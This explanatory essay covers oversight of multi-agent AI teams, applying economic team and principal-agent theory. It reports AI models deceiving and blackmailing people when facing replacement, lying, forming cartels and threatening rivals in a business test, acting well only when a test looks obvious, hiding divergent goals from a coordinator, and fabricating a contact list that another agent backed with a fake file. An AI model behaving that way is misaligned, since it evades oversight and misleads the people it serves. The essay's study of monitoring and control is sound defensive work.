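Ao and colleagues point out that disagreement between agents isn't enough reason to ask a person. If two reviewers disagree about the wording of a log message and a mistake would take only 20 minutes to fix, a 30 percent chance of error gives an expected loss of 6 minutes, less than the human review would take. Agreement isn't enough reason to skip human review either. If unanimous approval of the database change were as unreliable as in Kohli's panel, the chance of a mistake would be 9.1 percent, and acting without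 human review would have an expected loss of about 45 minutes, three times that of review.

The rule requires a good estimate of the chance of a mistake, which an instance may not have. Pavlíček and colleagues cite research showing that a model's stated confidence is unreliable. A developer could instead use records of how often similar changes went wrong. Review also takes longer when too many cases wait for the same person. If each database review took 30 minutes including the delay, the break-even chance would be 6.7 percent. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that agents may overload human oversight faster than people can intervene.

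### What a reviewer has to see

Suppose the targets in the two-module example are t₁ = 2 and t₂ = −1, and each instance has set its module to its own target. The loss is 9, all of it from the mismatch between the modules. A reviewer who sees only one module's ticket and setting will find nothing wrong. Requiring two such reviewers to approve each ticket won't help, however accurate and independent they are.

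A reviewer who sees both settings, 2 and −1, can tell that they differ but needs the original objective to know that the difference matters. The reviewer also needs both targets, because the same settings would be optimal if the targets were 5 and −4. A reviewer with all of this can tell that the settings should be 1 and 0, which would reduce the loss to 3. The instances would get 3.5 by following the team optimum without communicating. The review does better because it combines facts that neither instance had together, so it removes some information loss as well as correcting a bad rule.

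To catch departures from the whole objective, reviewers need the original objective, the combined result and the reasons for each part. In the software teams that Shen and colleagues studied, reviewers knew the ticket but often not much more, and the simple review measures tried there did not close the ethics gap.

Even a reviewer with the original request may not notice what is missing. In Song's experiment, GPT-5.4 found 58 percent of factual errors but only 21 percent of missing functions when it could see the request. Its overall score was almost the same with and without the request. A reviewer can spot a wrong statement by reading it, but to find a missing function it has to check the product for each item in the request. A developer could make this check an explicit step.

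The reviewer should see the facts behind a choice, but perhaps not the author's verdict on it. Pavlíček and colleagues hid from their reviewing model whether a quotation was supposed to support or refute the claim, because earlier research had found that a model's judgement moves towards a score it has already seen, even when told to ignore it. In the two-module example, the reviewer needs to know that t₁ is 2, but not that the author thinks the setting is right.

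### Checking the parts and checking the whole

Few experiments with agent teams directly compare reviewing each part with reviewing the joint product, but the fact-checking experiment by Pavlíček and colleagues comes fairly close. They had one model read all the evidence and judge the claim, and they also tested a procedure that checks an argument piece by piece. In that procedure, two instances propose findings, each with a quotation. A program confirms that the quotation is real, another instance judges what it shows, and fixed rules derive a verdict from the findings that pass. If none passes, the procedure gives no verdict, which counts as an answer of "not enough information."

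| Procedure, using the 9-billion-parameter model | Right out of 300 | Tokens per claim |
|---|---|---|
| One reading of all the evidence | 186 | 3,754 |
| Majority of five readings | 196 | 18,678 |
| Piece-by-piece check | 164 | 17,244 |
| One reading, replaced by the piece-by-piece verdict if there is one | 195 | about 21,000 |

The piece-by-piece check did worse alone mainly because it gave no verdict on 132 claims, 63 of which the single reading got right. When it did reach a verdict, it was useful as a correction, fixing 16 of the single reading's mistakes and introducing 7 new ones. But five complete readings did just as well with slightly fewer tokens, so the gain isn't evidence that checking the pieces is a better use of tokens.

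Two cases show how a check on each piece can fail. In the first, the claim was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals. The researchers had removed the relevant evidence, but a passage about another claim mentioned a prank website called React 365. The passage had nothing to do with animals, but the quotation was real and the reviewing instance accepted that it refuted the claim, so the rules produced a verdict. In the second, three sources put tourism at 8 to 11 percent of Kenya's GDP, which refuted a claim of 24 percent. The procedure gave no verdict because one of its rules required the claim to state a year, and it didn't. Three of the models that read all the evidence at once got it right.

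Reviewers can also take evidence for part of a requirement as proof that the agent met all of it. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* found that models checking agents' work often did this. A checklist of small requirements might help, but it would still leave out any requirement that its author forgot.

Checking a whole piece of software usually means running it. In Anthropic's game-building experiment, changes that merged cleanly still produced bad games, which a reviewer could have discovered by playing one. But a test of the joint product may not show which part is at fault. Carlini isolated faults with mixed builds, in which an established compiler handled most of the files. If a single faulty file among sixteen breaks the build, replacing half of the suspect files with reliable versions at each step will find it in four tests. A fault that appears only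 when two files interact takes more work to find, because replacing either file makes the fault disappear.

A developer can therefore review the parts to catch local mistakes early, when they are easy to fix, and test the joint product to catch what the tickets left out. Testing the joint product requires someone who can see all the parts. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems where one organization governs every agent from those where the agents belong to several organizations. In the second kind, the way agents interact can cause a failure that no single organization's controls cover. The organizations would have to agree in advance who may inspect the joint result and what each must disclose for the inspection.

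## Rewards, supervisors and the limits of the incentive view

A reviewer who shares the author's aim may miss a fault but gains nothing by letting it through. Economists who study firms usually assume instead that employees do less than they should unless somebody gives them a reason to do more, because effort is tiring and the results belong mostly to someone else.

In 1972, Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz based a theory of the firm on the difficulty of measuring each person's contribution to joint work. In their best-known example, two men load heavy cargo onto a truck together. The total weight loaded in a day doesn't show how hard each man lifted. If they split the earnings, either can work less hard and bear only part of the loss. Alchian and Demsetz concluded that such a team needs a monitor. The monitor should keep whatever remains after paying the others, because that gives him a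 reason to watch closely.

*Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), by Bengt Holmström, shows why sharing a team's whole output among its members fails, and describes a remedy that doesn't require monitoring them.

### Why a share of the result is too little

Suppose each of n workers chooses an effort e, which adds e to the team's output and costs the worker e²/2. The marginal benefit to the team is 1 and the marginal cost is e, so the team does best when each worker chooses e = 1. But a worker who gets an equal share of the output receives only 1/n of what extra effort adds, and so chooses e = 1/n.

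| Workers | Effort of each | Output minus cost, per worker | Share of the best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 75% |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 36% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.095 | 19% |

*Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004), a set of notes on Holmström's paper, explains why a cleverer split wouldn't restore full effort. Suppose everyone works at the best level and then output drops a little. Nobody can tell who eased off, so to deter everyone, the rule must cut each worker's pay by at least what that worker could have saved by causing the drop. With n similar workers, total pay must fall by about n times the drop in output. But a rule that always pays out exactly what the team produces can cut total pay only by the drop itself.

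An outsider who may keep some of the output removes this limit. Social Science Space gives a venture capitalist as an example of such an outsider. With five workers, the outsider could promise each of them 0.6 if output reaches 5 and nothing if it falls short. A worker who eased off would save at most 0.5 in effort and lose the 0.6. The outsider pays out 3, keeps 2, and only has to measure total output. But the scheme has a trap like the one with the data formats. If four workers do nothing, the fifth should do nothing too, because reaching the target alone would take more effort than the 0.6 is worth.

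Later work found exceptions. According to Rasmusen (1987), workers who are wealthy enough or dislike risk enough can share out all their output and still work efficiently. *Joint Production in Teams* shows that if three or more workers each choose one kind of effort, two separate measures of their joint output nearly always make an efficient scheme possible.

### Who watches the supervisor

A monitor may also gain by not reporting what it finds. Jean Tirole's 1986 model of collusion has an owner, a supervisor and a worker. The supervisor sometimes finds proof of something the worker would like to hide, such as that the job was easier than it looked. The supervisor can suppress this proof but can't fake it. If silence is worth 10 to the worker, the worker can offer the supervisor up to 10 for it. To prevent this, the owner has to pay the supervisor at least that much for producing the proof,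 or change the worker's contract so the secret is worth less.

A supervisor may also skip the checks, because if workers nearly always do their jobs, a report of "all fine" will nearly always be right. David Rahman's *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (2012) proposes that the owner secretly ask the worker to slack off occasionally and pay the supervisor for catching it. If each check costs the supervisor $1 and the owner plants slacking in one check out of twenty, the payment for each catch must exceed $20.

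Adding supervisors may not help, because they can leave the monitoring to one another. *Performance monitoring by managerial teams* (Liang, Rajan and Ray, 2016) includes this risk in its model. Workers can sometimes monitor each other instead. *Formal vs. Informal Monitoring in Teams* (Gershkov and Winter, 2014) finds that this can replace some of the owner's monitoring when each worker's effort makes the others' effort more valuable, but not when one worker's effort can substitute for another's.

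### Instances without wages

An instance receives no pay and gives up no free time when it works, so the calculation that stops a worker at e = 1/n doesn't apply. But training can create a similar tradeoff. Suppose five instances train together, and each loses points for the tokens it uses. Checking one more file loses an instance 1 point and raises the team's score by 3. If the training process divides the score equally among the five, the instance gets 0.6 for the check and learns to skip it. If every instance gets the full 3, it learns to check.

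The developer can give each instance the full 3 because a training score isn't money, so giving it to one instance takes nothing from another. Holmström's difficulty comes from having to divide a fixed output, and a developer never has to. (Even for people, pay is only part of the answer. Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, his Nobel lecture, describes how he moved from models of pay to broader ones, in which firms also use non-financial instruments.)

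Bribes don't carry over directly either, but a supervisor that runs the same model as the workers may share their blind spots or defer to them, which lets faults through just as a bribe would. Planted faults are useful here because they measure how much a supervisor misses, whatever the reason. They need to resemble real faults, and there need to be enough of them, because a supervisor that catches only 86 percent of faults will still catch all of 20 planted ones about one time in twenty.

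### Instances as agents with their own goals

Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, think much more of the theory carries over. In economics, a principal delegates a task to an agent who knows things the principal doesn't and may want something else. Rauba and colleagues treat a coordinator as the principal and its sub-agents as the agents. The coordinator can't see everything its sub-agents read, because its context is limited, and it can't inspect the computations behind their answers. They use the term "agency loss" for the gap between what the principal intended and what the system does.

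Two standard problems follow. In moral hazard, the agent does something the principal can't observe, as when a sub-agent pursues another goal while reporting that all is well. In adverse selection, the agent hides what kind of agent it is, as when a model behaves well until people trust it with more. Rauba and colleagues argue that AI safety researchers have been renaming these old problems, and that designers of multi-agent systems should build in remedies such as screening, reputation systems and audits.

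The paper cites experiments in which models deceived or blackmailed people when they faced replacement or a conflict of goals as evidence that goals diverge. Most of this evidence concerns a model dealing with people, and the paper calls its extension to sub-agents dealing with a coordinator forward-looking. The attack on Hugging Face six months later made divergent goals among instances harder to dismiss.

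The argument is weaker in its treatment of information. Rauba and colleagues say that unequal information causes no problem by itself if agents share the principal's goal and report truthfully, but team theory exists to study the problems it causes even then. The two module-writing instances share an objective completely and still do worse when they can't communicate. Agency loss, as the paper defines it, would therefore include losses from missing information and poor rules as well as from divergent goals.

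In the hidden-profile tests, GPT-4.1 instances often failed to share the decisive fact, but making each instance state everything it knew at the start removed most of the errors. This would probably have worked less well if the instances had a reason to conceal the fact. Much of the apparent divergence in ordinary teams also seems to come from agents failing to share information they have no reason to hide.

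### Telling a missing fact from a different aim

A developer can separate the explanations by supplying what might be missing, one item at a time. Suppose the targets in the two-module example are t₁ = 3 and t₂ = −3, and both instances get the same help. Instance 1 would then choose these settings:

| Instance 1 | Knows only t₁ | Also knows t₂ | Also has the whole objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the shared objective and a good rule | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
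| Has a narrow ticket but would serve the whole | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Cares only about its own module | 3 | 3 | 3 |

An instance that stays at 3 throughout may have a different aim or may not understand the objective. The developer can test which by changing what the instance stands to gain, for instance by telling it that nobody will score its module separately. That should change its behavior if it is favoring its own score, but not if it is confused. The developer can also compare cases in which the instance has reason to expect a check with cases in which it doesn't. If Rauba and colleagues are right, departures should be more common where checking is harder even when the instance has the same facts, so missing information wouldn't explain the difference.

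These comparisons need realistic settings. The agents in Krishnan's outage simulation were careful when the situation looked like a test of their honesty, so good behavior in an obvious test is weak evidence about how agents behave in ordinary work.

### Choosing the team and the reward together

Ray (2025), in *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents*, assumes that agents respond to rewards and asks how many agents there should be and how strongly to reward them. The model has n identical agents, each choosing an effort e at a private cost of ce²/2. The designer sees only the sum of their efforts plus random noise with variance G(n)σ², where G rises at an increasing rate as the team grows. Each agent gets a fixed payment plus b for every unit of measured output, and r measures how much it dislikes variation in its pay.

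If each unit of output is worth q, the best reward rate for a team of n is

b = q / (1 + rcG(n)σ²).

Noisier measurement calls for a weaker reward, because a strong one exposes the agents to a lot of risk, for which the designer has to compensate them. The designer can also reduce noise by making the team smaller. Suppose G(n) = n², q and c are 1, and rσ² is 0.01. If the noise variance then quadruples, the results are as follows:

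| | Team size | Reward rate | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 10 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| After, with the same team | 10 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| After, with the best team | 5 | 0.5 | 1.25 |

The designer does better by halving the team than by keeping all ten agents and cutting their reward. The reward rate stays the same. The proof covers only cases where G is a constant times a power of n, although Ray's abstract presents the unchanged rate as a general result. In other cases the best reward changes, but by less than it would with a fixed team.

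Ray then adds a supervisor, which can spend resources to reduce the noise. Its own pay depends on the same noisy measure, so it measures more carefully to reduce its own risk, which also reduces the workers' risk. Better supervisors can handle larger teams, and the designer does better by matching the best supervisors with the best workers. But a supervisor isn't always worth having. By Ray's formula, if G(n) = n², the designer gains from one only if the best team with a supervisor is more than twice as large as the best team without one.

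Before this mathematics was applied to AI, Liang, Rajan and Ray (2008) reached very similar results for human organizations in *Optimal Team Size and Monitoring in Organizations*. Not all such models agree. In *Project Characteristics, Incentives, and Team Production*, the best team gets larger as a project gets riskier.

Ray's assumptions fit current language-model agents poorly. These agents don't usually earn a payment that rises with measured output, and nobody has to compensate them for risk. Ray suggests that a machine might still avoid variable payoffs because a very low one could exhaust its budget and shut it down. That could become realistic for agents that manage their own funds. But the results depend heavily on this risk aversion. If r is zero, the best reward rate is simply q, however noisy the measurement, and every additional agent raises profit, so the team has no best size.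 Ray also offers no experiment with language models.

Part of the incentive view may apply even to agents that earn no wages. If joint results become much harder to interpret as a team grows, smaller teams are easier to evaluate and train.

### What training can teach instances to want

The conflicts that incentive theory assumes could come from the way developers reward instances during training. In the two-module example, suppose each module's own loss is the square of its distance from its target plus half of the mismatch. An instance that learns to maximize its reward would end up with one of these rules:

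| What the reward measures | Setting the instance learns | Expected team loss |
|---|---|---|
| The team's result | tᵢ/2 | 1 |
| The team's result, minus what it would have been if this instance had stayed at the default | tᵢ/2 | 1 |
| Its own module's result | 2tᵢ/3 | 1.11 |
| Its own module's result, minus the other's | tᵢ | 2 |

Rewarding the team's result gives every instance the right aim, and Park and colleagues' trained teams improved with this kind of reward. But each instance's reward also depends on what the others do, which makes it hard to learn which actions helped. In a large team, one instance's good decision may barely change the reward.

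Subtracting the reward that would have resulted without the instance's action removes some of that luck. If the targets are Gaussian and t₁ is 1, this cuts the variance of instance 1's reward from 0.75 to 0.25 without changing the best setting. Ray mentions a 2018 training method by Foerster and colleagues that assigns credit in a similar way. However, the developer has to know or estimate the subtracted reward, which is much harder in a large codebase than in a formula.

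Less exact ways of dividing credit can go wrong. Anderson expects that if training rewards agents for how much they appear to contribute, they may learn to leave work to others, claim credit they haven't earned, or obscure their contributions so that others can't take credit for them.

Relative reward does the most damage in the example. Each module bears half of the mismatch, so it cancels out when the training process subtracts one result from the other, and each instance learns to ignore it. An instance would also gain by withholding a fact that could improve the other's module. Comparison can still provide useful information, such as which of two instances worked faster on the same slow server. Holmström's 1981 draft of *Moral Hazard in Teams* concludes that "Competition per se is worthless", meaning that comparison helps only by providing such information.

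There is some evidence that competitive behaviour can come from training. In Vending Bench Arena, a test in which agents run competing businesses, Claude models lied, formed cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anderson reports that Anthropic attributed this to training on business tasks and training to resist hostile agents. When Anthropic left this training out for Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared.

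Anderson warns that training with an added model that penalizes such behaviour may make it subtler instead of removing it if the behaviour still earns a high reward. Reid and colleagues advise developers to keep safety monitors' scores out of the training reward so that the monitors remain useful as evidence.

### Supervising the group

Their report, which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government in August 2026, also covers supervision once the agents are at work. An organization that runs all the agents can set each one's permissions and inspect every exchange. For this case, Reid and colleagues offer a selection of controls and leave each organization to choose among them according to what is at stake.

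Many of the controls depend on a shared record. Reid and colleagues suggest logging each agent's actions, its intermediate results, what it passed on, and what it inferred from the messages it received. Every instance should have its own lasting identity in the log, since recording only that "the coding agent" took an action is of little use when forty copies were running.

A shared record can also spread a mistake. This happened in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and files. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name, which other agents took as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for it, more than eight hours each, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. Nothing suggests that any of them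 had a goal other than organizing their event. Reid and colleagues recommend recording who created each shared file and on what evidence, and periodically checking important facts against an outside source.

A complete log may not show who was at fault. In Krishnan's simulation, no single note made the record of the outage false. Reid and colleagues therefore suggest deciding in advance which person is accountable for each agent and the process it carries out. Dismissal and legal liability don't deter an instance, but they can influence the person who configures it. That person also needs the power to pause the work, withdraw access and undo changes. Stopping a coordinator should also stop every agent it has started.

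Human supervisors also need monitoring. The report suggests limiting how many cases each supervisor reviews, and tracking how quickly they approve requests, how often they overrule the agents and how many planted errors they catch. If the queue grows beyond the limit, the organization should slow the agents down or add reviewers. To see how much overload affects decisions, it can have people with enough time review the same past cases and compare their decisions with those made under normal pressure.

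To check the joint outcome, Reid and colleagues recommend comparing the final product with the user's original request and testing the whole system before deployment. They would start with a few agents in an isolated environment, then add more agents and more realistic conditions as confidence grows. Testers can also introduce faults, such as a missing sub-agent, a corrupted result or two tools that contradict each other, and see whether the group stops the fault from spreading or makes it worse. Each test has to be repeated many times because the same starting point can lead to different outcomes.
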